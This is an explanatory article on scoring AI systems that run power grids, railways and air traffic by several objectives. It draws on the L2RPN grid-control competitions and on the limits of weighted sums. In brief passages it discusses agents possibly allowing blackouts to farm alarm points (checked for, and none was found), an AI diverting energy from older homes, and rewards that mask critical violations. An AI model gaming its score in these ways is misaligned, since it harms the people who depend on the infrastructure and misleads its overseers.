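# Judging AI in critical infrastructure by several objectives, and why a single performance score fails

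## What are the competing aims of an AI system that runs critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means the physical and digital systems on which a society's health, safety and economy depend, such as power grids, railways, air traffic control and water supply. The organisations that run these systems increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, spot faults and suggest or carry out control actions. They want AI to help keep supply reliable, bills low and emissions falling, without placing an unfair share of the burden on any single town or company. Each of these aims is an *objective*, something the system should achieve or avoid. These objectives conflict, and people who build and study such systems disagree about whether one number can represent them all.

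### An overloaded line on a windy day

A *transmission system operator* is the company that runs a high-voltage grid. Suppose the wind farms in the north of its area produce more power than one line can safely carry to the cities in the south. An overloaded line heats up and expands, and if nobody acts in time, automatic protection disconnects it. Its power then moves to neighbouring lines, which may also fail, and this can end in a blackout. Operators try to prevent this by applying the *N-1 criterion*, the rule that a grid must keep working after the loss of any single element. A grid can break this rule even when every line is within its limit, if one failure would overload another line.

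Relieving grid bottlenecks is routine in countries with a lot of wind power. It cost Germany about €3.07 billion in 2025, according to the network regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026).

The cheapest remedy is to reconfigure a substation, changing which lines its switches connect so that part of the power takes another route. This costs next to nothing, and German law gives such network measures priority over payments to power plants, as Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke note in *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems* (2026). However, this rerouting usually involves opening connections, and Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut warn in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) that many such actions take the grid out of its well-understood, fully connected state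 and into a less secure one.

The operator can instead pay a gas plant south of the bottleneck to produce more, while a plant north of it produces less. Engineers call this redispatch. It leaves the network as it was, but it is expensive and burns fuel. In 2025, German operators increased output most at gas plants, by 4,143 gigawatt-hours, followed by hard coal plants, at 3,144.

Curtailing a wind farm, which means ordering it to produce less than the wind allows, wastes clean power. German operators curtailed 9,379 gigawatt-hours of renewable power in 2025, or 3.5% of renewable generation. German rules compensate the owners, leaving them financially about where they would have been without the order, so others pay for much of the loss. This compensation cost about €433 million that year. Curtailment still affects some areas more than others. The think tank Agora Energiewende (2026) found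 that about a third of municipalities in the area of Bayernwerk Netz, a Bavarian distribution company, lay in zones where curtailment took more than 3% of the year's renewable output.

Finally, an automated system can hand the decision to a human, which helps only if the human has enough time to decide. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe a "last time to decide" for every action in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. According to Westerbeck and colleagues, planners who search by hand for a good substation setting typically need about 45 minutes in Germany and aim for under 30 in Belgium. A search that long is fine when planning from tomorrow's forecast, but too slow when a line is minutes from disconnecting.

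### Scoring the options

An *indicator*, or key performance indicator (KPI), is a measured quantity that stands for an objective. For safety, Westerbeck and colleagues take the highest flow that any single failure would cause on each line, subtract the line's limit, and add up the excess over all lines:

overload = Σ max(highest flow after any single failure − line limit, 0)

Zero means every line stays within its limit after any of the modeled failures. The table below uses a simpler, related measure, the loading of the most heavily loaded line after the worst single failure. Cost is in euros, and environmental harm is in tonnes of extra carbon dioxide. Fairness has no agreed indicator, so the table uses the largest share of a year's output that any one district loses to curtailment. The numbers are made up, and lower is better in every column.

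| Option | Safety: worst loading after one failure | Cost | Environment: extra CO₂ | Fairness: largest district loss | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 112% | €0 | 0 t | 3.0% | On the Pareto front, but breaks the N-1 criterion |
| Reconfigure the substation | 99% | €500 | 0 t | 3.0% | On the Pareto front |
| Curtail the wind farm | 88% | €20,000 | 60 t | 3.2% | On the Pareto front |
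| Pay a nearby gas plant | 85% | €40,000 | 150 t | 3.0% | On the Pareto front |
| Pay a distant gas plant | 90% | €55,000 | 190 t | 3.0% | Dominated by the nearby gas plant |

Curtailing the wind farm causes emissions because other plants replace its power, which is why curtailment and redispatch often go together in practice. The table has no row for handing over to a human, because the results are those of whatever option the human picks, plus the delay.

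An option is *dominated* when another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The nearby gas plant beats the distant one on safety, cost and emissions and equals it on fairness, so there is no reason to choose the distant plant on these indicators. The *Pareto front* is the set of options that no other option dominates, which in this case is the remaining four. It includes doing nothing, which is dangerous but saves €500. The front is therefore a weak filter and has to be combined with a *constraint*, which is a limit that an option must meet however well it does on other objectives. Limiting the loading to 100% rules out doing nothing. Neither dominance nor the constraint can decide between the three options that are left.

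Choosing among these options requires a further rule. A *lexicographic ordering* ranks options by the most important objective and uses the next only to break ties. With safety first, the nearby gas plant wins by three percentage points, and its €40,000 cost and 150 tonnes of emissions are ignored. The usual alternative is *scalarisation*, which turns several indicators into one number. Its most common form is the *weighted sum*, which multiplies each indicator by a fixed weight and adds the results. If only safety and cost are counted, the best option for the same grid depends on the value assigned to each percentage point of loading: reconfiguring the substation at €1,000, curtailing the wind farm at €3,000, and paying the nearby gas plant at €10,000.

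A weighted sum also allows *compensation*, in which a good result on one objective makes up for a bad result on another. At €1,000 a point, the €19,500 that the substation saves over curtailment outweighs eleven points of safety margin. Whether that trade is sensible depends on how well €1,000 reflects the value of a point of margin.

### What AI does in the three networks, and who is in charge

TenneT, the Dutch transmission system operator, uses an AI tool for nearly the same problem. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version that covers nine substations in one part of the Dutch grid. In the evening, the tool searches for schedules of substation settings for the next day, based on five objectives: low line flows in normal operation, low flows after a failure, few moments of switching, few open connections inside substations, and little switching from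 one setting to the next. Operators see about 20 to 30 schedules and choose among them. The five objectives don't include emissions or fairness, so even a tool designed for several objectives covers only part of the list in the table.

Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, count GridOptions among the first AI decision-support tools in any grid control room, and class it as leaving full control with the human. Other grid operators have kept to the same arrangement. In California, according to Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, AI agents go through more than 500 requests for next-day outages in under eight minutes each night, and human reviewers keep the final say. (Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system with the grid operator.)

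Some systems, however, act without a human decision. In the first half of 2025, Switzerland's grid operator, Swissgrid, put an "autopilot" into service that buys control energy, the short-notice power that keeps generation and consumption in balance. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, it calculates how much is needed, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without the operator's approval, while the operator monitors the overall picture. On that description, once the balance is secure, the task has close to one objective left, keeping the cost low, which may be part of why Swissgrid could automate it.

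On the railways, dispatchers respond to delays and defects by changing a train's speed, route or platform, and a decision that keeps one train on time can delay another. Running more trains serves more passengers but makes punctuality and comfort harder to maintain. Mussi and colleagues describe two proposals for using AI in this work. In one, software reschedules trains automatically and supervisors adjust settings such as priority rules and delay thresholds. In the other, dispatchers and software work through alternatives together. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom state in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the industry currently applies AI only where safety is not at stake.

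Air traffic control is, if anything, more manual. Supervisors divide the airspace into sectors, and split or merge them as traffic and staffing change, without an integrated tool. More aircraft per sector means more capacity, but also more work for controllers and a higher risk of a critical event. Rerouting flights at short notice makes the system more flexible but harder to plan around. The proposed AI system would predict when sectors need to change, taking account of flight time and fuel burn, and either recommend a new layout or implement it.

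Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, sort such arrangements by the human's role. Software may act alone (as in balancing that takes milliseconds), act under a supervisor who can interrupt it, need approval before each action, or work within goals and limits that people set. The paper recommends the last of these for crises. Swissgrid's autopilot looks like the supervised kind, and GridOptions looks like the kind that needs approval. One network can use several of these arrangements at once.

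### Reward, evaluation score and acceptance criterion

A single number can be used at three separate points in the life of such a system, and people arguing about "the score" often confuse them.

One is the *reward* in *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise that reward. *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version. At each step, the system observes the state s of the network, takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a). Training searches for the *policy*, the rule for choosing an action in each situation, that gives the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. Because R(s, a) is a single number, whoever defines it must combine safety, cost, emissions and fairness before training starts, or leave some of them out. RAND's *AI and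 the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* gives an example of what could happen if one is left out: an AI system might divert energy from older, less efficient homes if doing so maximised the grid's performance.

An *evaluation score* compares finished systems, as when the organisers of a grid-control competition rank the entries by one total. It need not match the training reward, so an evaluator can report overloads, costs and emissions separately even if the system learned from one merged reward. A score for one operator's system may also miss its effects on neighbouring operators. In thousands of simulated runs of a power grid, RAND researchers found that overall performance began to fall as more grid operators gained AI, because those without it struggled to respond to their neighbours' unexpected moves.

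An *acceptance criterion* decides whether a system may operate at all. In railway engineering, functions at the highest safety level, such as the interlocking that keeps trains off conflicting routes, must have fewer than one dangerous failure per hundred million hours of operation. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues point out that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy, which falls far short of this standard. The limit is a single number, but it covers only safety rather than combining several objectives. It works as a constraint, so no gain in punctuality can make up for a breach.

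European Union law adds further conditions. The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on categories of AI system it calls *high-risk*. A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

### The case for keeping the aims apart, and its opponents

Before anyone can train, compare or approve a system for the overloaded line, someone has to settle on a *value specification*, which states the objectives the system must serve, how to measure each, and what to do when they conflict. Proponents of the multi-objective view hold that no single score can specify all this. They argue that a fixed set of weights resolves conflicts in advance and out of view, and lets savings offset risks that the people responsible might never have accepted. They would keep the objectives separate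 in training and evaluation, set hard limits where people intend a limit, and leave the remaining choice to someone accountable for it.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) found trade-offs among operating objectives such as line loading and switching frequency on a five-node test grid. Westerbeck and colleagues don't merge the objectives because, they say, it is hard to put an explicit cost on every aspect of a riskier grid. Their tool shows operators a Pareto front instead. Two European transmission system operators were testing the tool in May 2026.

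The multi-objective view has serious opponents, and the example of the overloaded line also supports their case. Donkiewicz and colleagues, who worked with all four German transmission system operators, treat relieving such a line as a single optimisation problem. The aim is to lower congestion costs, and the line limits under every modelled failure are hard constraints. They discussed seven of the resulting plans with operators, and all seven passed a first assessment. Critics can also argue that a choice is a trade-off whether or not anyone writes it down. An operator who pays €40,000 for the gas plant has put a minimum price on the extra safety margin, and a written price is easier to check and apply consistently than one in the operator's head. Software that must act within seconds also cannot wait for a person to choose from a Pareto front.

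The two camps also differ less in their mathematics than one would expect from the argument. GridOptions finds its varied schedules by drawing many random sets of weights and solving a weighted sum for each. Viebahn and colleagues avoid committing to one set of weights before the operator has seen the alternatives, partly because the operator may have information that was not available to the computer when it ran.

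## What does one overall score hide?

In 2019, RTE, the French transmission system operator, began a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). AI systems operate a simulated grid, and the organisers rank them by a single score. The organisers revised the score several times to cover more of what matters in a control room, and they published enough detail for outsiders to work out what each version left out.

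The basic task stayed the same. Competitors submit an *agent*, a program that receives the state of the grid every five simulated minutes and chooses an action, such as reconfiguring a substation. As on a real grid, a line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects. If any consumer loses power, the run counts as a blackout and ends. Competitors may train their agents with any reward, but the organisers score the finished agents on *scenarios* that competitors have not seen, each usually a week of simulated demand, generation and line failures.

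### From spare capacity to operating cost

The 2019 grid was small, with 14 substations and 20 lines, and agents could only switch lines and reconfigure substations. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, describe a score that measured the spare capacity, or margin, on each line:

margin = max(0, 1 − flow ÷ limit)

line score = 1 − (1 − margin)²

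Because of the square, reducing the load on a line adds more points when the line is closer to its limit. Going from 90% to 80% of the limit adds 0.17 points, while going from 20% to 10% adds only 0.03. The organisers summed the points over all lines and time steps. A blackout reduced the score for the whole scenario to zero, so an agent that failed in the last five minutes got the same score as one that failed in the first five. The score did not include cost or emissions. Leaving out cost mattered little that year, because the permitted actions are nearly free.

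In 2020, agents could also pay power plants to change their output. That year's main competition had two tracks. In the robustness track, on a grid of 36 substations, a program called the opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The adaptability track used 118 substations and varied the share of renewable power. According to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), the organisers now added up each scenario's operating cost and converted it to a fixed scale. An immediate blackout scored −100, matching an agent that never acts scored 0, and completing the scenario scored 80. Agents could earn up to 20 more points by also reducing the cost of energy losses. The final score was the average over 24 weekly scenarios.

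This kind of score counts a blackout as a very large cost. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski et al., 2022) explains that the 2022 edition calculated this cost by multiplying the electricity left to supply by its current price. The result is so much larger than the other costs that an agent that completes a scenario always outscores one that doesn't. Within one scenario, the score therefore works like a lexicographic ordering with blackouts first.

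Averaging over scenarios again lets good results in some offset blackouts in others. Suppose, on the 2020 scale, that one agent completes 18 weeks at 80 points each, but the grid blacks out immediately in the other six, for −100 points each. Its average is 35. Another agent completes only 12 weeks at 80 points each, and in the other 12 the grid blacks out just when it would have if the agent had never acted, for 0 points each. Its average is 40, so it ranks higher with twice as many blackouts. One could defend this ranking, since a late blackout is better than an early one, but a grid operator choosing between the two agents would surely want to know how many blackouts each one had.

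The average also hides the conditions in which an agent fails, which would be very useful for an operator to know. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both 2020 tracks, scoring 59.26 for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability. Its agent failed to finish nine of the 24 robustness scenarios, and almost all of those nine were in winter, when demand is highest. The seven adaptability scenarios it failed to finish all had about 27% or 32% renewable power, the highest shares tested.

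Nobody won the 20 points for cutting energy losses. Baidu's agent learned from the simplest possible reward, how long it survived, and no entrant trained with several separate rewards, although the simulator allowed it. This was a sensible way to compete, because survival was worth 80 points and cutting losses was hard to start on. As a result, the score measured only survival, even though its formula included both objectives. Marot and colleagues wondered what the right incentive would be, and wrote that the multi-objective evaluation "could be framed differently in the future."

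### Adding a call for help

For 2021 the organisers took up a different objective. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, argue that operators will stay in charge of real grids for the foreseeable future, so an agent needs to recognise when it is out of its depth and call a human in time. Agents could now send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid, and the total became

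score = 0.7 × operating cost score + 0.3 × alarm score

An agent that sent alarms constantly would catch every blackout but be useless. To prevent this, the organisers gave each agent an *attention budget*, a simple model of how often it may disturb a human. Each alarm uses one point, and the budget refills at 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent with less than one point cannot send an alarm.

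The alarm score for a scenario was 100 if no blackout occurred and −200 if one occurred without a valid alarm. A valid alarm, raised between 60 and 10 minutes before the blackout, earned up to 100 points. The score was highest at 35 minutes and was reduced by a third if the alarm named the wrong area. A perfectly announced blackout therefore earned the same alarm score as no blackout, and only the operating cost score made preventing the blackout the better result. The organisers looked for agents that had deliberately allowed blackouts in order to earn alarm points, and found none.

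The two best agents each avoided a blackout in 16 of the 24 scenarios. In the other eight, the winner gave a valid alarm five times and the runner-up four times. Some of this was luck, because in two scenarios both agents sent their last alarm at about the right moment, but Marot and colleagues think they would probably have sent another, later one if they had had any budget left. The organisers credited both agents with good operational performance, faulted them for imprecise alarms and careless use of the operator's attention, and concluded that they "cannot yet be considered trustworthy enough." The winner's total of 57.45 doesn't show any of this, including the blackouts without a valid alarm in three of the 24 week-long scenarios.

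However, the total did not hide a conflict between its two components. The top five agents ranked in the same order on operating cost and alarms, so any positive weights would have kept them in that order. This is evidence that a single score can be harmless.

It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula made the alarm score largely a second measure of survival. Every week without a blackout earned 100 alarm points, so surviving 16 of 24 weeks added 66.7 points to the alarm score even without any alarms. The winner finished with 51.94. It lost 25 points for three unannounced blackouts and regained only part of that with valid alarms.

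The organisers' experiments suggest that the underlying aims can conflict. They attached the same simple alarm rule to two agents, one that never acts and one that searches for remedies. The passive agent gave a successful alarm in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios and the active one in 10. When they improved the rule by simulating possible line failures in advance, the figures rose to 21 and 13. Neither agent completed a scenario. An overload almost always brings down a grid that nobody is operating, so the blackout is easy to predict. A capable agent resolves many overloads, so the same signs produce false alarms that use up its budget, and the blackouts that remain have more complicated causes.

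### A winner that depends on the weights

The 2022 edition was designed around a future carbon-neutral grid, with less than 3% of its electricity from fossil fuels, but still ranked agents on the cost of losses, paid actions and blackouts. The 2023 edition added a separate component for environmental aims. More was also at stake by then, because the Île-de-France region, which surrounds Paris, offered up to €500,000 towards a research project by the winner and RTE (Jumelages-Partenariats, *France/Ile-de-France Region and RTE launch the "IA Challenge for Energy Transition"*, 2023).

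The agents ran a grid of 118 substations with 30% renewable power, based on plans for France in 2035. Alarms gave way to alerts, which an agent was to raise when it expected that it might not cope with a line failure in the next hour. The scoring code published by RTE (2023) contains the weights:

score = 0.6 × operation + 0.25 × warning + 0.15 × renewables

The operation score covers energy losses, paid actions and blackouts, as before. The renewables score rises as an agent curtails less wind and solar power. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) gives the results of the top three agents. Artelys, which also develops decision tools for TenneT, entered one of the agents. The last two columns of the table are new calculations from the published component scores.

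| Agent | Operation | Renewables | Warning | Published total | Total with equal weights | Total without warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artelys | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 | 64.96 | 69.25 | 66.24 |
| Second agent | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 | 64.11 | 69.67 | 69.16 |
| Third agent | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 | 60.82 | 65.38 | 65.58 |

Artelys finished 0.85 points ahead of the second agent, which was slightly better on operation and 13 points better on renewables. Artelys made up for both with a lead of about 12 points on warnings.

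How far would the weights have to move to change the winner? Neither Artelys nor RTE published the following calculation, which is new here. Keep the weight on operation at 0.6 and call the weight on renewables r, which leaves 0.4 − r for warnings. The second agent's lead over Artelys is then

0.6 × 0.41 + 13.00 × r − 12.16 × (0.4 − r) = 25.16 × r − 4.618

This is positive when r exceeds about 0.184. The actual weight was 0.15, so shifting 0.034 from warnings to renewables would have put the second agent first. It also wins with equal weights, and by almost three points if warnings are excluded and the other two weights keep their proportions. Excluding warnings is plausible, because a separate track of the same competition, on adapting to a more realistic simulator, scored agents on operation and renewables alone.

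The second agent dominates the third: it scored better on all three components, so no positive weights can reverse their order. The ranking of the top two, however, depends on how much a timely warning is worth compared with wind and solar power that would otherwise go to waste. Reasonable people could disagree about this, but someone who saw only the totals would not know that the ranking depended on it.

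How much each objective affects the total also depends on the range of its score. In RTE's code, the warning score for a scenario can fall as low as −300, while the renewables score stops at −100. After weighting, the worst warning score takes 75 points off a scenario's total and the worst renewables score takes off 15. The weight on warnings is less than twice the weight on renewables, but an agent with the worst score on both loses five times as many points for its warnings.

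The score's components also miss some objectives. The 2023 organisers wanted agents to limit carbon emissions, but used curtailment as the indicator. In the example of the overloaded line, an agent would score better on curtailment by paying the nearby gas plant than by curtailing the wind farm, even though the gas plant adds more carbon dioxide. No edition scored fairness, so an agent that always curtailed the same district would have scored no worse for it than one that spread the same amount across districts.

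A reversal like the one between the top two is possible only when the scores are close enough and the strengths different enough. A later article, *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory*, tests three versions of one agent on 208 weekly scenarios from the 2023 competition. The version whose regional controllers work independently is the best on renewables, with 90.14 against 88.56 for the version whose controllers take turns. It is also the worst on warnings, with 35.07 against 44.61, and it completes 135 scenarios instead of 150. The aims conflict slightly, but the single score still ranks these two versions dependably because, with operation weighted at 0.6, no division of the remaining weight can put the independent version ahead of the turn-taking one.

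Accounts differ on who won in 2023. Artelys says it placed first on the final leaderboard, but the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists a team from La Javaness as the winner and Artelys as second. The prize was a grant for a research project, and groups had to submit an application form, so the award may have depended on more than the leaderboard.

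### The organisers' case for one number

A contest uses a single score because it has to produce a winner. As Serré and colleagues write, "To rank the participants, we need a score function." If the organisers had reported only the Pareto front in 2023, Artelys and the second agent would both have been on it, and someone would still have had to decide who got the prize money, perhaps by a rule that nobody had written down beforehand.

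The organisers also had a scientific reason. Researchers who invent a method usually choose the test as well, and can spend months tuning their own method and very little time on its rivals. Marot and colleagues argued in 2019 that a contest separates the two jobs, because one group defines the problem and everyone else gets the same time to solve it. The results support this, since some fashionable methods lost to less fashionable ones on the common score. In 2020, a simple expert system that tried 200 preselected actions came second in the adaptability track, ahead of most of the reinforcement learning entries. In 2022, according to van der Sar and colleagues, the agents in second and third place did no learning. Reinforcement learning researchers comparing their own systems on their own tests might have taken longer to find this out.

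The scores were also repeatable. The best teams kept their order between the 2020 practice phase and the final test on hidden scenarios, except for one that had fitted its agent too closely to the practice scenarios and lost 10 points. This is good evidence that the score measured something stable about the agents, but not that the organisers chose the right weights, since a badly weighted total can be just as stable.

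The organisers' best defence of the weights is that anyone can challenge them. RTE's code lets users change the weights, provided that none is negative and they add up to one, and it returns the separate components along with the total. The reversal calculation above takes a few minutes because RTE published the formula and Artelys published the components, including the one on which it did worst. When the components are shown beside the total, very little about how they trade off is hidden. Most of the harm comes when the total is reported alone, for example in a press release or a procurement document.

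But this defence applies only to reported components. The operation score is a sum of energy losses, paid actions and blackouts, and Artelys' results don't list them separately. The second agent's lead of 0.41 on operation could come from fewer blackouts or from cheaper remedies, which are very different to an operator.

### What researchers have done with the score since

van der Sar and colleagues list no edition after 2023. They also point out a gap in the rules that all the scores inherit. The simulation requires an agent only to keep the grid running as it currently stands, and doesn't enforce the N-1 criterion. The opponent's attacks encourage some caution, but in 2021 they came about once a day and could hit only ten of the lines. An agent could therefore complete a week with full marks for survival after spending hours in states that no control room would accept.

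Researchers still use the competitions as a benchmark. According to the organisers' website, L2RPN's *Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, the two 2020 tracks remain open to new entries. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) returns to the 14-substation grid of 2019 to compare an agent inspired by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games, with the types of agent that did well in earlier years. An established test has obvious appeal, but it also keeps researchers working on objectives chosen years ago.

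Others have kept the simulator but handled safety separately from the total score. *RL2Grid* (2025) offers a standard set of grid tasks with common rewards and separate safety constraints, and found that five well-known learning algorithms still left a lot of room for improvement. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) leaves safety to a "shield" that operates while the agent is running, and tests it on the 2021 grid. Its runs stop after 200 time steps, which is less than 17 hours at the competition's five-minute pace, so its survival rates can't be compared with those of agents that had to last a week. Some researchers also train agents on this simulator with several separate rewards.

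*Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) gives the single score more influence than it had in the competitions. The paper uses AI to design the rewards from which grid agents learn, and it accepts or rejects each design according to the competition's operating cost score, averaged over 16 four-week scenarios. For every time step that the agent survives, the score includes the cost of energy losses and of changes to power plants' output, at the current price. After a blackout, it includes the cost of the entire demand in every remaining step, at the highest price. Thirty of the agent's 273 possible actions curtail renewable power, but the score has no separate component for renewables or for warnings. In the competitions, a team that cared about either could write it into its own reward. When the score also selects the reward, an objective missing from the score affects training only if pursuing it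 also lowers the operating cost.

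## Why does a weighted sum lose information?

In the 2023 competition, a small change in the weights would have produced a different winner. Organisers could choose weights more carefully, but a weighted sum loses some information whatever the weights are.

### Compromises that no weights can select

Suppose a grid operator scores three plans from 0 to 10 on safety and on cost, with higher scores being better. One plan scores (10, 0), another (0, 10), and a third (4, 4). If safety has weight w and cost has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the weights must be at least 0.5, so the better of the two extreme plans always totals at least 5 and beats the third plan. Yet neither extreme plan dominates (4, 4), and an operator who requires at least 3 points on each objective would choose (4, 4) because no other plan qualifies.

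If we plot the plans on a graph and stretch a rubber band around them, the band and everything inside it form the *convex hull*. A weighted sum can select only the points that the band touches on the side facing higher scores. The straight line between the two extremes passes through (5, 5), and the compromise falls below that line, so a weighted sum can't select it.

Engineers have known about this limit for decades. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) traces it to a 1985 paper by Koski and to *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997), which already described it as well known and explained the geometry. The limit doesn't matter if the Pareto front bulges outward everywhere, since each point on the front then has a set of weights that selects it, according to a theorem in *Novel insights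 into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026). If the front curves inward all the way, a weighted sum finds only the two ends, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows.

*ParetoChat* (2026) notes that gaps are also common when the options are discrete. Substation switches are discrete because each is either open or closed. In the example of the overloaded line, each of the three acceptable remedies has the best weighted sum at some price per percentage point of loading: the substation (99%, €500), curtailment (88%, €20,000) and the nearby gas plant (85%, €40,000). Suppose instead that curtailment costs €35,000. It is still cheaper than the gas plant and much safer than the substation, so it stays on the Pareto front. But it scores better than the substation only if a point is worth more than €3,136, and better than the gas plant only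 if a point is worth less than €1,667. No price satisfies both conditions, so no weighted sum selects curtailment. TenneT's GridOptions tool, which searches with many random sets of weights, has the same limitation. If each search finds the true optimum, drawing more weights will never find a schedule of this kind.

Reinforcement learning may avoid this problem by allowing random choices. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if a policy may choose its actions at random, the set of average results it can achieve has no inward curves, so each point on the front is optimal for some choice of weights. In the first example, tossing a coin between the extreme plans gives (5, 5) on average, which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives.

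But each toss gives either (10, 0) or (0, 10), so an operator who needs at least 3 points on each objective never gets an acceptable result. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the example of a reservoir, where nobody should consider a policy that might open the dam gates and drain the water towards a town, however good its other outcomes are. Lu and colleagues also found that almost all weights lead to the extreme policies. The coin toss is optimal only when w is exactly 0.5, and even then it ties with both extremes.

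A minimum requirement on each objective solves the problem, as the rule of 3 points did, and so does a suitable nonlinear score. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, recommend the Tchebycheff score. This method multiplies a plan's shortfall from the best achievable value on each objective by that objective's weight. The plan's score is its largest weighted shortfall, and the plan with the lowest score wins. With equal weights, each extreme plan scores 5 and the compromise scores 3. The compromise wins for any w between 0.375 and 0.625, so the operator doesn't need to choose an exact weight. Qiu and colleagues proved that this score can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, including those that never act at random, but they left open how to compute the non-random ones efficiently.

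Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, use the convex-hull limit as part of a broader case against training AI on a single reward. The limit alone is an argument only against weighted sums, because the Tchebycheff score is also a single number and avoids this limit. It doesn't settle whether some nonlinear score would always suffice.

### The price of a blackout

A weighted sum must assign a number to a blackout, and any finite number acts as a price. Suppose a cheaper way of running the grid saves S euros and raises the probability of a blackout by Δp, and the penalty for a blackout is P euros. The weighted sum favours the cheaper way whenever

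S > Δp × P

With a penalty of €50 million and savings of €20,000 a day, the break-even point is an added blackout risk of 20,000 ÷ 50,000,000, or 0.04% a day. An operator who ran the grid at that limit for a year would save €7.3 million and accept about a 14% chance of at least one extra blackout. Making the penalty ten times larger lowers the break-even point to 0.004% a day but doesn't remove it. A large enough penalty can rule out a guaranteed blackout, as the 2022 competition's score did within a single scenario, but not a small enough chance of one.

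Letting a high score on one objective offset a low score on another isn't always a mistake, since every decision about safety spending puts some price on safety. But fixed weights apply the same price in every situation, including ones that nobody considered when setting them. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) find that the rewards used to train language models also allow this, so a high score on one dimension can mask a critical violation on another.

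Multiplying the scores instead of adding them makes it harder for strong results to offset a weak one, but doesn't prevent it. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, points out that strong results can hide a severe shortfall when scores are added, whereas a zero on any objective with nonzero weight makes the whole product zero. For example, a plan that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three objectives has a higher average than one that scores 0.55 on all three (0.60 against 0.55), but its product is zero. If its weakest score rises to 0.25, however, its product is about 0.20 against 0.17, and it ranks higher again.

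Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, tested a different nonlinear rule on real systems. The Apple researchers trained language models to answer medical questions, with another AI model grading each answer on 5 to 17 criteria. When they put the criteria on a common scale and averaged them, their mid-sized model scored 43.1% for communication on a separate medical test but only 12.3% for completeness. Completeness may simply be harder, so this gap alone doesn't prove that one compensated for the other. The comparison with their own rule, a soft minimum, is more informative:

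soft minimum = −(1/k) × ln(average of e^(−k × score))

This rule is the ordinary average when k is close to zero, and it approaches the lowest score as k grows. Scores of 2 and −2 have the same average as two scores of 0, but with k = 1 the first pair gets about −1.3 and the second gets 0. With this rule, the largest model's best test result, averaged over five training runs, rose from 0.207 to 0.254. In single runs of the mid-sized model, completeness and accuracy improved while communication got somewhat worse, as one would expect if high communication scores had been making up for lower scores on the other two under averaging. On a simpler task with only two rewards, final accuracy was about the same under both rules.

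When people mean a limit to be absolute, a constraint works better than a weighted sum. Bao and colleagues recommend constraints or a lexicographic ordering for such cases. For example, an operator could cap the added probability of a blackout at 0.01% a day. This still allows some risk, but no amount of savings can raise the cap.

### When a third option reverses the order of the other two

Euros and percentage points need a common scale before they can be added. If the raw numbers are added, the indicator with the largest numbers determines almost the entire result. Montero and colleagues observed this when they trained a model on two rewards, one for correct commands and one for the required format. With raw addition, the correctness reward far outweighed the format reward, and the model was slow to learn the format.

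A common solution is to rescale each indicator to the range of the options under comparison, so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0. But adding an option that is worse than the others can then change how the others rank. Take the two more expensive remedies for the overloaded line at their original prices, with a weight of 0.4 on safety and 0.6 on cost. Then add a power plant abroad that is no safer than curtailment and costs €100,000, so that both of the others dominate it.

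| Option | Worst loading | Cost | Total, first two options only | Total, all three options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curtail the wind farm | 88% | €20,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pay the nearby gas plant | 85% | €40,000 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Pay a plant abroad | 88% | €100,000 | not included | 0.00 |

A higher total is better here. With two options, curtailment scores higher than the gas plant. Adding a third option that nobody would choose puts the gas plant first, although nothing about the first two has changed. The third option widens the cost range from €20,000 to €80,000, so the gas plant's extra €20,000 is only a quarter of the range, and its cost score rises from 0 to 0.75. This raises the implied value of a percentage point of loading from €4,444 to €17,778. The gas plant scores higher than curtailment once that value exceeds €6,667.

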